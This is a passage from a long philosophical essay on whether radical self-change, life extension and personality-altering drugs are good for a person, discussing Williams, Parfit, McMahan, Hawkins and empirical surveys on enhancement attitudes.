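Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) makes the best-known argument for taking that fear seriously. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir of life that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and withdrawn, and everything is joyless to her, because "in the end it is the same". She stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thinks her decision was rational, and that anyone who lived long enough would have the same reason to make it.

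### What makes a longer life worth wanting

We have many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. Someone who expects to be here next winter wants a warm coat, but she doesn't live for the coat. A categorical desire, as Williams calls it, gives her a reason to go on living. She may want to finish a novel, win a political fight or see her children grow up. Such desires needn't be grand, and Behrendt (2022) notes in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* that Williams also counted everyday sources of happiness.

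Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live for ever. It must "clearly be me who lives for ever", and the life must be adequately related to the aims for which I now want to survive. He argues that no human life could go on meeting the second condition. If Elina's character stays fixed, she will in time have done, or tired of, everything that can interest a woman like her. If her character changes, new interests may save her from boredom, but the woman deciding today whether to drink the elixir has no stake in them. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, expects her later self eventually to become more foreign to her than her next-door neighbour is now.

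Williams can accept that Elina would still be the same person if her interests changed. Tanyi and Karlander (2013) point out in *Immortal Curiosity* that he treats bodily continuity as enough for identity, so she could meet the first condition however much she changed. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, instead takes him to hold that a present and a future person must share some categorical desires to be the same person. But that reading fits badly with Williams's story of the prisoner who expects to be tortured.

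If identity survives changes of character, someone with no fear of dying next year can still decline endless growth. She may be certain that she will wake up every morning as the same person, yet see nothing of value to her in the life she will be leading in six hundred years.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, support this with a case from Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more years, probably happy ones, but it would transform her personality. She would hate the sports she likes, love the music she despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Ben Bradley disagrees, arguing that keeping the same character doesn't matter to a person's own good as long as she is still the same person. Some of the reluctance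 may also be about how suddenly the cure would change her.

### Staying the same without getting bored

If the woman could keep her present character and stay interested in things, she would not have to choose between boredom and change. Some projects have no natural end. John Martin Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin imagine someone who wants to read every novel but can never finish because people keep writing more. Shelly Kagan replies that the appeal would run out even if the supply did not, and that after millions of paintings a new one would no longer be new in any way that mattered. Fischer thinks many pleasures, such as hearing a favourite song, return after enough time away. Christopher Belshaw adds that people forget, and that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring partly because one remembers the other nineteen. Forgetting might keep a very old woman entertained, but it would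 destroy some of the links to her past that she is afraid of losing.

Mitchell-Yellin now thinks that the debate has paid too much attention to desires. Someone who wants a watch should stop wanting it once she has it, but if she values it, she goes on thinking it is good, minds when it gets scratched, sees reasons to look after it and is moved to do so. A woman who married at eighteen may still value her marriage in her eighties, as she holds her dying husband's hand. If values are what we live for, satisfying our desires is less of a threat than Williams supposed. The greater danger is that we will lose the things we value, as this woman is about to lose her husband.

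Tanyi and Karlander rely on curiosity to sustain a person's character. They distinguish a restless appetite for collecting knowledge from a calmer interest in how events turn out. Either could last indefinitely, because nobody can picture a completed body of knowledge. But the restless kind might destroy the person's character, either by exposing her to so many influences that she has no settled self or by crowding out her other interests. The calmer kind leaves room for the rest of her life, and although wanting to see what happens next is a modest reason to live for another century, it doesn't require her to become a different sort of person.

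Nobody has lived long enough to show who is right. The philosopher Gorman grants that people with certain special psychological features might enjoy an endless life, but argues that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and Timmerman answer that refusing is also a bet, since it risks missing out on infinite good. A real patient may not have to make either bet. Elina could stop taking the elixir, and if the surgeon's treatment must be renewed every few decades, the woman can agree to another century without committing to living forever.

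### How much of her would remain

Even if she is never bored, she will probably change, and small changes add up quickly. Suppose she loses 5% of her remaining psychological connections to her present self each year. After *n* years she keeps 0.95ⁿ of the original connections, which is about 60% after 10 years and 8% after 50. Yet on any one day she loses only about 0.014% of those she has left, far less than the half that would break Parfit's chain, so she remains psychologically continuous with her present self.

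The assumption that all connections fade at the same rate is crude. Suppose instead that a fifth of them are core values, which she loses at 1% a year, and that she loses the rest at 6%. She still loses 5% of her connections in the first year, but the total that remains slowly diverges from what a uniform 5% rate would leave.

| Years from now | Everything fades at 5% a year | Core values fade at 1%, the rest at 6% |
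|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 61% |
| 20 | 36% | 40% |
| 50 | 8% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.5% |

These patterns would be hard to tell apart in a ten-year follow-up study, but after a century one leaves her with more than ten times as much as the other. In the second pattern, almost everything left by then is core values.

She has to decide whether her concern for the woman she will be in 50 years should depend on their unbroken continuity or their 8% connectedness. If her concern fell in step with connectedness, by 5% a year, even an endless life would be worth no more to her than 20 years at full weight. When she was considering the brain operation, she compared 30 more years with 300. Weighted by connectedness, these are worth 15.7 and 20 years, so the minimum chance of survival at which she should accept rises from 10% to 79%. A moderate risk of dying in surgery would then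 be reason enough to refuse.

But an ordinary life could show the same decline. A woman of 25 who loses 5% a year has 8% left at 75, and by these weights she should prefer twelve days of pain at 75 to one day now. Few people would call that sensible, because the pain will hurt her however much she has changed. The weights are more plausible for aims. If she is raising money for a concert hall and expects to have lost all interest in music by the time it opens, she has little reason to look forward to attending the first night. So neither figure can determine how much she should care about everything in her future. Continuity is enough to give her a reason to care about her future suffering, while connectedness affects whether she will still be someone who enjoys what she now hopes for.

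This distinction is a problem for Williams. If pain in five hundred years would be bad for her, then enjoyment in five hundred years would seem to be good for her, whatever she was enjoying by then. Tanyi and Karlander reply on his behalf that future pleasure requires only that she be the same person, and so fails the second condition. Their reply follows from that condition, but it gives someone who doubts the condition no new reason to accept it.

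Samuel Scheffler, in a passage that Behrendt quotes, thinks Williams's deepest worry concerns "ordinary, mortal life", in which having a character at all is in tension with being able to engage with the world. If so, the argument applies to any very long life, even a finite one, and in some degree to a life of ninety years. It then seems to count against growing up as well. David Benatar makes this objection about young children, who have almost none of the categorical desires they will have as adults. Pereira and Timmerman write in their survey that one of them wanted as a child to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher did. It would be absurd to conclude that he had no reason of his own to reach adulthood.

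### The direction of change

Few people mourn growing up, perhaps because it usually improves them. The transhumanist philosopher Max More makes the direction of change central to his theory, transformationism, set out in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014). He accepts Parfit's reductionism but denies that a person's concern for her future self must match the connectedness between them. She may reasonably care more, because she values her life as a whole, because her later self may be closer to the person she would like to be, or because growth is one of her aims.

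In chapter 4 of *The Diachronic Self* (2014), More imagines two futures, several decades away, in which a person keeps 40% of her present characteristics. In one, she has shed traits she is ashamed of and gained abilities she always wanted. In the other, her good nature and abilities have declined. More explains that the direction of a change doesn't affect the degree of connectedness, but does affect what she has reason to want. A patient who refuses a treatment only because it would leave 40% of her present self hasn't yet considered what would replace the other 60%.

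People may also overestimate how much they would lose. Max More holds that values and long-term projects matter more than memories and everyday beliefs. He describes a CIA analyst who leaves to lobby for changes in schools. The analyst's days are completely different, but he is still acting on the same fear for American society. Connectedness also measures how much of the old self survives, not what share of the new self it makes up. If the woman keeps 60 of 100 equally important characteristics and acquires 900 new ones, her connectedness is 60%, although the old characteristics are only about 6% of her new self. Growth that consists mainly of additions may take away very little of what she has now.

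Susan Wolf held a similar view, that caring about our whole lives is reasonable because it makes them go better. Parfit objected that a pattern of concern can have good effects and still be irrational. If we had to endure weekly ordeals and could schedule them for Tuesdays, it might help us not to care about future Tuesdays, but that would not make it rational. In reply, More argues that pain feels the same on a Tuesday, so a moment's thought shows the indifference to be mistaken, while caring about one's whole life involves no such mistake. He concedes that it is also rational to care less about a distant self who is very different. His theory therefore supports people who welcome a long transformation, but it does not show that those who decline one are mistaken.

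Raymond Martin describes a painless operation that would make people stronger, more generous and more intelligent, but would erase their memories of their lives. Martin thinks that most people would have it, and concludes that many of us want to be fulfilled more than we want to exist. More agrees that many people would choose the operation, but doubts that they would cease to exist. He argues that someone who values honesty will not choose a dishonest ideal self, so her values would survive the operation, and that her values are a larger part of who she is than her memories. He allows that a sufficiently drastic and sudden improvement could replace a person, just as a massive stroke could.

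### Approving each change as it comes

Over several centuries, the woman's idea of who she would like to be will probably change too. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, none of which has to run its whole length. If the woman takes up astronomy before she tires of politics, she is not left without a reason to live. Mikel Burley argues in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) that neither Chappell nor Williams has firm grounds for their claims. Still, Chappell's picture does describe how most people's projects change between the ages of twenty and seventy.

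Tanyi and Karlander also suggest that the woman could choose at regular intervals whether to continue, instead of choosing once for all eternity. To choose once, she would have to find a reason for eternity in what she cares about today. If she can choose again every ten years, she only needs a reason for the next ten. They borrow from Williams's later work the idea that a new aim gives her a reason only if she could reach it by a "sound deliberative route" from what she already cares about. Reflection counts as such a route, but brain surgery, hypnosis, moving rhetoric and religious conversion do not.

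Tanyi and Karlander doubt that this rescues her from Williams's argument. Williams held that people's characters include limits on what they can bring themselves to do. She could never reason her way past those limits, so she couldn't go on changing for ever without some non-rational upheaval, which would break the chain. But if someone afraid of losing her character has such limits, they should reassure her, because some of her present character will last as long as she does.

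The idea of a deliberative route provides a test of good change: the person must understand each change and approve of it for reasons that grow out of what she already values. An implant could pass this test. The surgery gives the woman no reason to love chess, but she may have had excellent reasons for wanting to love it. The test becomes unreliable if an earlier change has corrupted her judgement. For example, if the clinic's third upgrade makes patients trust the clinic more, she will happily approve the fourth and fifth, but her approval will be only weak evidence that those changes are good.

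She could honestly approve each change and still end up with a character she would now hate. At 5% a year, she loses 40% of her remaining connections each decade. She might accept that five times in a row, yet refuse the whole 92% loss if offered it at once. Marya Schechtman argues that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly, and uses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his wealth to the peasants and fears that age will make him a conservative who keeps it. Altshuler suggests that the nobleman might even prefer a sudden transformation, because it would spare him the gradual erosion of everything he believes in. Peter Goldie replies that the old landowner can be ashamed of his youthful ideals only because they were his, so he has plainly survived. This reply doesn't address the young man's fear about what he will do with the land.

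Altshuler prefers to judge from the present whether to live forever, because a person who relies on looking back can only wait and see. Waiting is a sensible way to deal with possible boredom if she can stop at each renewal. But it protects the nobleman poorly, because he will approve of himself at every stage. His present values deserve extra weight because he can explain that the peasants would go hungry if he changed, whereas a child who dreads becoming a philosopher can say only that it sounds strange.

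In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a father uses geometry to reassure a boy who is afraid of how much he will change over thousands of years. One can carry an arrow across a curved surface in small steps, keeping it parallel to its previous position at each one, but two routes to the same place may leave it pointing in different directions. Similarly, a person who approves of each step can stay true to herself as she changes, without fixing in advance who she will become.

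### A world that changes around her

A woman whose character stayed the same could still lose her reasons for living if the world changed enough. Behrendt finds this worry in a brief passage of Williams's essay that most of his critics have overlooked. If Elina's experiences keep varying, she can keep her character fixed only by staying detached from them. Unlike boredom, which comes from having had too much of what one likes, the alienation Behrendt describes affects someone who still wants more of it but finds that other people no longer care about it.

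Behrendt deliberately uses small examples: bookshops stop selling printed books, a close-knit town fills up with chain stores, and young people have never heard of the music one loves. People can still read and listen at home, but Behrendt argues that many activities get part of their meaning from others who share them. As those people disappear, a person may withdraw to protect what she values, then find that pursuing it alone feels empty. Each loss is trivial, but the losses add up over decades, so a longer life gives them more time to do harm. Behrendt does not claim that this harm is inevitable, and some people adapt much more easily than others.

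This weakens the case for refusing self-modification in order to stay the same. People who keep their character can still lose their way of life, because it also depends on a neighbourhood, an audience and a language that others are free to abandon. If the surgeon could make the woman more adaptable, or give her a taste for the music of 2300, she would have a good reason to consider it. She could develop new enthusiasms without giving up the old ones, as Max More's account recommends, and perhaps find a few people who share both.

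Removing her old attachments would be harder to justify. If she minds that nobody reads printed books, an operation that stops her minding will make her more comfortable but will not save any books. Stopping the treatment and dying would not save them either. Behrendt points out that a long-lived mortal's concern often extends to people who will live after her, so her death would not resolve what troubles her. While she can still do something to protect what she values, she has a reason to stay alive and keep caring about it. When there is nothing left to protect, Mitchell-Yellin would say that it no longer makes sense to value it, though she may still cherish the memory. At that point she loses less by changing, and if she can find nothing new she would want to care about, declining another renewal may be reasonable too.

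## A drug that lifts depression and changes the personality

The woman with the artificial brain would have decades to get used to each change in her character, but drugs can work much faster. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes patients who took the drug for conditions such as depression. Some who had been shy and tentative became confident and decisive, and several asked to stay on it after their symptoms had gone. Erler (2013) points out in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* that it is hard to tell whether Prozac improved on these patients' normal selves or ended a depression that began early in their lives.

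Hawkins avoids this difficulty by inventing a patient and stipulating exactly what the drug will do to her.

### Sharon and Chloe

Sharon is a talented painter who has had repeated episodes of major depression since she was a young adult. During an episode she can't paint or do much else, and the illness has damaged her relationships. She comforts herself by thinking that depression and artistic talent go together. Some evidence supports the link. Kay Redfield Jamison's *Touched with Fire*, which Hawkins cites, reports a study that found depression 8 to 10 times more common among artists and writers than in the rest of the population, though nobody knows why. Sharon has come to see her illness as something she must endure to have her talent, and even to be a little proud of it. She feels that other people's lives lack depth. A medication could help her, but she fears that it would make her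 shallow and less creative.

Hawkins supposes Sharon is right about what will happen. The drug will end her depressions, but it will also subtly alter her personality, and she will give up her career as an artist. She will find other work that absorbs her as much as painting does now, and accomplish more in it. She will be able to sustain loving relationships, and will later think her decision was excellent. Sharon doesn't want any of this now. Hawkins thinks taking the drug would still be good for her, and expects most readers to agree.

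Hawkins counts a change as radical if it alters several core values or a deeper feature such as personality, so this change qualifies. Radical changes can also be disastrous. The usual example is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull. In the best-known version of the story, his personality changed permanently and his life went badly afterwards, though scholars dispute how much he changed.

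Hawkins's second character, Chloe, has a fairly good life, but her values and personality sometimes get in the way of her goals. A scientist offers her a procedure he calls "the magnificent alteration". It would erase all her beliefs, memories and values, then give her the levels of extroversion, conscientiousness and other traits that most often lead to a good life. Her old life would no longer suit her, so she would have no reason to go back to it. Studies of earlier patients show that the procedure works very well. Chloe is appalled, and Hawkins thinks most people would share her reaction.

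### Reasons that come from the future

Hawkins is attracted to what she calls the future-based reasons view. On this view, a person choosing for her own sake has most reason to choose the available future with the greatest balance of good over bad for her. What is good for her at a later time depends on what she and the world are like at that time. Something isn't good for her later just because she wants it now, or because she would want it if she were fully informed. The view doesn't specify which things are good, so a hedonist can count only happiness, while other theorists can add friendship, achievement or knowledge.

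This makes Sharon's case easy. The medicated life contains more happiness, more success and better relationships, so she has most reason to take the drug. Her present dislike of that life doesn't count against it, because the dislike won't last.

But the same reasoning implies that Chloe should accept the alteration, because it would make her future better. Hawkins finds this very hard to believe. Chloe already has a good life, and seems to have little or no reason to exchange it for one in which she remembers nothing and cares about different things. Anyone who accepts the future-based view therefore has to find a difference between the two women.

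### Why identity does not separate them

Hawkins rejects the obvious suggestion that Chloe won't be there to enjoy the better life. Chloe wouldn't be there if we were essentially persons and could not survive a complete break in our psychology. Hawkins's reason for rejecting this is Williams's prisoner, who seems right to fear torture even if his captors erase his mind first. If that is because he would still feel the pain, the same reasoning implies that Chloe would be there to enjoy the happiness.

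Someone unmoved by the prisoner can still say that Chloe dies and Sharon survives, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose the scientist works slowly, and each day leaves Chloe with 60% of the psychological links she had the day before. After ten days she has about 0.6% of the original links. Parfit's chain of strong connectedness requires only half the usual links from one day to the next, so she survives on the more permissive versions of his account. Yet she would surely be just as appalled by this as by the overnight change.

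Perhaps, then, Chloe survives but loses her character identity. Almost any theory of character implies that she becomes a new self, but many imply the same about Sharon. One such theory is that core values make people who they are. A few years after starting the drug, Sharon will care very little about most of what seemed important to her before, and old friends will notice how deeply she has changed.

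Narrative theories may do slightly better. Hawkins doubts that Sharon could fit her recovery into a single coherent story, since she would eventually have to admit that she had never been as deep, or other people as shallow, as she thought. That doubt seems too strong, because "I mistook my illness for a gift" is an intelligible story, and no more abrupt than St Paul's conversion. But Chloe could learn from the clinic's records that she had once chosen to start again, and a narrative theorist would have to explain why she could not make that story her own.

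Even a theory that drew the line between Sharon and Chloe would have to explain why crossing it is bad for the person who does. One could simply declare that radical change is bad in itself, and worse the more radical it is. Hawkins objects that this gets the right answer "at the price of great mystery".

### The cost of starting again

Hawkins's own explanation relies on transition costs, the welfare a person loses after a radical change while she builds new projects and relationships. If she no longer enjoys her work or her friends' company, she goes without those goods until she finds new work and new friends, which takes time.

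Hawkins gives no figures, but some invented ones show how this works. Suppose Chloe's present life is worth 6 units of welfare a year. After the alteration she would have five bad years at −2, and then 9 a year for the rest of her life. With 40 years left, staying as she is gives her 240 units, while changing gives her 305. With only 10 years left, the totals are 60 and 35, and she should stay as she is. After the five bad years she would be 40 units behind and would then catch up at 3 a year, so she needs about 18 years in total to break even.

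Sharon has much less to lose. Suppose depression limits her present life to 3 units a year. She will keep her memories and perhaps some of her friends, so her transition might last only two years, at 1 unit a year, before she rises to 7. Over 40 years she gets 120 units without the drug and 268 with it, and she breaks even after three years.

How much Chloe would lose in the transition depends on what is good for people. A simple hedonist could advise her to look for easier pleasures instead of a new career or close friends. If that shortened the transition to one year at 3 units, followed by 8 a year, she would get 75 units by changing and 60 by staying, even with only 10 years left. Hawkins counts such advice against simple hedonism. On a richer theory, where relationships are worth more when they have lasted a long time, she would lose much more by starting again.

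Transition costs explain well why people with decent lives should rarely start again, especially when they are old. They explain less well what is wrong with the alteration if Chloe is 30. By the figures above, her transition would have to last almost 11 years before refusing became the better choice. Hawkins answers that we should doubt the figures. In the real world, the alteration would probably be worth it only for someone whose life was miserable and who had no other prospect of engaging work or close relationships.

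That may well be true, but Chloe's horror doesn't seem to depend on how long she thinks it takes to make friends. The clinic could find every patient a job she will love and introduce her to former patients who are likely to get on with her. That would remove most of the hardship of the transition, though the clinic couldn't give her a friend she has known for twenty years. Chloe would presumably be just as appalled. Either her reaction is mistaken, or she is reacting to something other than that hardship.

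### A discount for becoming a stranger

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) offers a different explanation. McMahan invented the case of the twenty-year-old whose treatment for a fatal disease would transform her personality, which he calls "The Cure". The treatment would also erase all her memories. He stipulates that the sixty years after it would be better, as a whole, than her entire life if she refused. He thinks people are still reluctant to take it because she would become "a complete stranger" to herself as she is now. Hawkins describes the choice as one between radical change and death, but the patient who refuses can expect up to five more years without pain or disability, and those years would clearly be hers.

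McMahan holds the embodied-mind account, so he thinks she would survive the treatment. But he argues that how much she should now care about a future good depends on both how good it will be for her when it comes and how strongly she is tied to herself at that time. The ties are mainly the psychological links that Parfit counts as connectedness. McMahan defines her time-relative interest in the good as its value multiplied by the strength of these ties, on a scale from 0 to 1.

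McMahan doesn't say how to measure the ties, but we can work out how strong they would have to be before a person should accept. The table uses the figures above for Sharon and Chloe. We assume that each year in The Cure is worth 7 and, for simplicity, we give full weight to the life each person would have if she refused.

| Choice | Total if she refuses | Total if she accepts | Accept if the ties are stronger than |
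|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon, 40 years left | 120 | 268 | 45% |
| Chloe, 40 years left | 240 | 305 | 79% |
| The Cure | 35 | 420 | 8% |
| Chloe, if she would otherwise die tonight | 0 | 305 | 0% |

This separates the two women as Hawkins wanted. Sharon will keep her memories, her appreciation of art and probably most of her beliefs, so her ties to her medicated self could easily be stronger than 45%. Chloe's ties to the person who wakes up would be far below 79%. The patient in The Cure needs only 8%, so her decision is much closer than McMahan's description suggests. If the treatment would still work in her fourth year, she could also live most of her five years before deciding.

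Some philosophers would object that once Sharon is living the medicated life, she will have strong interests in it. The blog post *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019) replies that McMahan's followers should count only the interests a person will have whichever option she chooses. Otherwise, a patient who took The Cure would create the interests that justified taking it. Ben Bradley thinks this rule has absurd results. It seems to imply that if Mikey tries a food he had no interest in trying and likes it, trying it did him no good. According to the post, Bradley is confusing interests with desires. Mikey always had an interest in pleasure, and after the meal he is still closely connected to his earlier self. Much of what the drug would do for Sharon also serves interests she already has. Being free of depression is in her interest now, even though she has learned to be proud of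 her depression.

Another worry is that the discount would count against growing up and becoming wiser. McMahan answers that people usually improve through their own efforts, and that wanting to be a certain kind of person and then becoming one is a strong tie between the earlier self and the later one. Sharon's recovery would carry out her own intention if she took the drug because she had come to want to be well, but not if she gave in to her family's nagging. When improvement simply happens to someone, as in a religious conversion, McMahan thinks the ties it breaks are trivial compared with the gain. But he doubts that it would be in a person's time-relative interest to suddenly become like a god.

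### Why weak ties should matter

McKerlie (2005), in a review also titled *The Ethics of Killing*, asks why these ties should matter to prudence at all. Parfit can answer that identity consists in them. McMahan thinks identity consists in the continued functioning of the brain, so he has to appeal to examples, above all The Cure. Readers who would take the treatment without hesitation may therefore see no need for the discount.

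McMahan also appeals to our beliefs about infants. Most people think death is a greater misfortune for a thirty-year-old than for a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. Weak ties would explain this, since a newborn has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it would become. McMahan admits some circularity, because he later uses the discount to defend these same beliefs. McKerlie mentions a rival explanation, that we don't regard a newborn as the kind of being whose loss could be tragic. If that is right, our beliefs about infants are no evidence about Chloe, who is an adult.

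The discount doesn't depend on McMahan's theory of survival. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, rejects the embodied-mind account in favour of the organism account, but largely accepts McMahan's view of how much we should care about our futures. Hawkins rejects the discount. She allows that many people may care less about a radically different future self, but doubts that this shows they have less reason to care. It is fair to ask for more than a feeling, but Hawkins also relies on one when she says that the alteration would be bad for Chloe, and transition costs only partly explain that feeling.

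### When the alternative is death

Suppose now that Chloe will die tonight unless she has the alteration. On the future-based view she should clearly accept, since she would get 305 units instead of nothing. On McMahan's view the answer depends on whether she has any ties to the woman who would wake up. That woman would have Chloe's brain, still capable of consciousness. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan holds that this is enough for a minimal degree of concern about one's future, which would give Chloe a weak reason to accept.

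McMahan's later work is less encouraging. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* holds that continuity of consciousness would make it rational for her to fear torture straight after the procedure, but would support much weaker concern about future benefits, or none. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* assumes that such continuity gives a fetus that has just come into existence no interest in living on. If the same were true of Chloe, she would have nothing to gain from 35 excellent years.

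She might even have something to lose. If the misery of the five bad years counts in full, as feared torture does, while the later benefits are discounted, her total is −10 plus 315 times the strength of her ties. If the ties are weaker than about 3%, that total is negative and she would do better to die tonight. This is hard to accept, because she would be glad to have that life for decades.

A defender of the discount doesn't have to go that far. At any strength between about 3% and 79%, Chloe should refuse when she has a good life to keep and accept when she would otherwise die. So the discount can fit both reactions as long as she has modest concern for the stranger she would become. The prisoner's fear suggests that people have some such concern, and it would be odd if all of it were about pain.

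### Whether present values have authority

Both views so far treat Sharon's love of painting as one fact among others. She may feel that it should settle the matter, because these are her values now and she is the one who has to choose. Hawkins's framework rules this out from the start, since it excludes any theory on which a person's life goes well because her desires are satisfied. It also excludes the idea that the shape of a life matters, so Sharon can't object that giving up painting after so many years would make her life a worse story. Hawkins argues against desire theories elsewhere, including in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), but excludes them without argument when discussing Sharon.

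In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) asks whether adapting one's desires to the world is as prudent as adapting the world to one's desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks it isn't. He imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. She would be equally well off either way, but Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent because it would create the preference that was supposed to justify taking it, and an act cannot justify itself in this way.

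Heathwood suspects that the example persuades us partly because we dislike mind-altering pills. Suppose Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it for a little longer. It would be strange to say she ought to stop thinking and sign up for the tests. Heathwood's other example is Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white but would prefer grey if he kept thinking, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. He seems to have no more reason to choose white now than to think for longer and choose grey.

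Riesen's case is convincing but very unlike Sharon's. Heathwood deliberately removes two features of Faith's case, that her desire is long-held and that being an astronaut seems the greater achievement. But Sharon has wanted to paint for years, and she thinks art is worth more than what most people do. If her present values have any authority, it more likely comes from features like these than from the mere fact that she has those values now.

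Even so, giving authority to Sharon's present values might not favour refusal. By Dorsey's rule, her future enthusiasm for another career is no reason to take the drug, because she will have it only if she takes it. But if she already wants lasting love and an end to her suffering, those are reasons to take it. Henry Sidgwick described another view, that a person's future good is what she would now want if she accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every option. Sharon's present desires would then decide, but only as they would be after she had imagined ten years without depression. Someone who has been ill for most of her adult life may find that very difficult to imagine, so her present reluctance is poor evidence of what she would want if she could.

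### What is left of Sharon's fear

Suppose Hawkins is right that identity matters only because of the goods that depend on it. Chloe's friendships are goods of this kind, since she can't keep them if she forgets her friends and no longer enjoys their company. Because goods like these are usually the best ones available to us, remaining who we are is usually important.

On this view, Sharon's fear is fitting. She would lose her career and the satisfaction of being an artist, and these losses give her a reason to refuse. The benefits outweigh that reason, but she can still regret what she is giving up. She can't list everything she would lose and then count no longer being herself as a further loss.

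Her fear of becoming shallow is harder to assess. If her depressions have given her an understanding of other people that the drug would take away, that loss counts against taking it. But "deep" may only be a flattering word for the person she has had to be, in which case she has less to lose than she thinks. She could try to settle this by naming something she understands now and would not understand on the drug.

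A real patient would also lack Hawkins's guarantee. Suppose the drug might fail in the worst way, ending Sharon's painting without lifting her depression and leaving her with 1 unit a year, or 40 in all. She should then take it only if the chance of success is above about 35%. Unlike Chloe, she may be able to try it for six months and stop, although by then she will be judging the trial with a slightly different personality.

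Another painter, a woman of 70 with mild depression, a long marriage and ten years to live, could have the same fear as Sharon and be right to refuse. If her present life is worth 6 units a year and the drug had the same effects on her as on Sharon, she would get 58 units by taking it and 60 by refusing.

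## Pills that would alter personality traits

Sharon's drug would end a serious illness, which gives her a strong reason to take it whatever it does to her personality. Healthy people have less to gain from a drug that changes personality, so their willingness to take one should show more clearly whether they object to the change itself. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008, *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits.

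### Traits that people would rather not improve

The researchers first asked people to rate how fundamental 19 traits were to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the full ranking. Kindness came first and empathy second, and emotional and social traits took most of the other high places. Self-control and creativity were near the middle. Abilities such as mathematics, concentration and music were in the lower half, and reflexes came last, just below rote memory and wakefulness. Episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life, came sixth from the bottom, although philosophers since Locke have put it at the centre of personal identity.

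Riis and colleagues found that people were much more reluctant to take a drug to enhance a fundamental trait, such as social comfort, than a less fundamental one, such as concentration. The concern they cited most often was authenticity, but when they judged which enhancements should be banned, they thought about competition and fairness. People who considered an enhancement morally acceptable tended to want it legal, but were not much more willing to take it themselves.

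When an advertising tagline described the drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to improve less fundamental ones.

A reluctance so easily removed may still have been based on a reason, because the two taglines make different claims. A man who is funny at home and silent at parties might believe that a drug for social comfort would let him be equally funny everywhere. If he is right, the drug would change his character less than he feared. A man who has never been funny anywhere would be acquiring a new trait. The manufacturer doesn't know which of them is reading the advertisement and has every reason to show them both the same one.

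A recent, much larger survey found that wording had a similar effect. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, asked 5,556 Americans about imaginary implants and genetic treatments. About 53% would adopt the one described to them. Calling the same change an enhancement instead of a restoration lowered that figure by about five percentage points, as much as the prospect of severe side effects did. About 28% would refuse a technology that improved health or productivity, however large the benefit. These people wrote about moral boundaries, human nature and dependence far more than adopters did, but most didn't want to forbid the technology to others. The survey had no question about losing oneself. If that were all they feared, a large enough benefit would probably persuade at least some of them, as a cure for depression might persuade Sharon.

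### Refusing in order to save face

People who turn down a kindness pill may be protecting their image. One reader of the Riis study suggested on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, that wanting to enhance a trait like empathy "shades into" admitting a deficit. Few people mind admitting to a poor memory for foreign words, but someone who says they want to be kinder implies that they aren't kind enough. The tagline result also fits this explanation, since wanting a drug that enables the real you doesn't imply that anything is wrong with you.

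Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) provide further support in a study of brain stimulation, *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*. They took the eight most and eight least fundamental traits from the earlier ranking and described an imaginary device that improves one ability at a time without side effects, but is in short supply. One group of 449 people rated how likely they would be to use it on themselves, and another group of 445 rated how likely they would be to use it on others, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups considered healthy and brain-injured users.

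Overall, it made no difference whether a trait was fundamental, because two opposite tendencies offset each other. According to the researchers' statistical model, people choosing for others were about 0.18 points more willing to alter fundamental traits than peripheral ones, while people choosing for themselves were about 0.17 points less willing. The overall result therefore seems to contradict Riis and colleagues, but the reluctance they found did reappear, though it was small and only occurred when people chose for themselves.

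People who thought that altering someone's kindness would destroy that person should be at least as careful with strangers as with themselves. The pattern makes sense if they think other people should be kinder. Medaglia and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that participants wanted to restore injured people's true selves and found it hard to imagine losing their own.

Embarrassment can't fully explain why people refuse to change their personalities, because they admit to many other shortcomings. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion or emotional stability. Embarrassment is therefore a better explanation for refusing to become kinder than for refusing to become more sociable.

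People may also be satisfied with the traits they consider fundamental. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked participants to choose which of their own traits they most wanted to keep or improve, and to rate how good each already was. The traits they wanted to keep averaged 76, and those they wanted to improve averaged 52. Of the moral traits participants chose, 78% were ones they wanted to keep. Someone who thinks she is already kind has little to gain from a kindness pill. Another of Hanson's readers worried that such a pill would make him kinder in every encounter, even where he is already kind enough. These are reasonable grounds for refusing if the people who give them judge themselves accurately, but they have nothing to do with a fear of becoming someone else. Researchers therefore can't measure that fear by counting refusals and have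 to ask about it directly.

### Changes that seem to threaten the self

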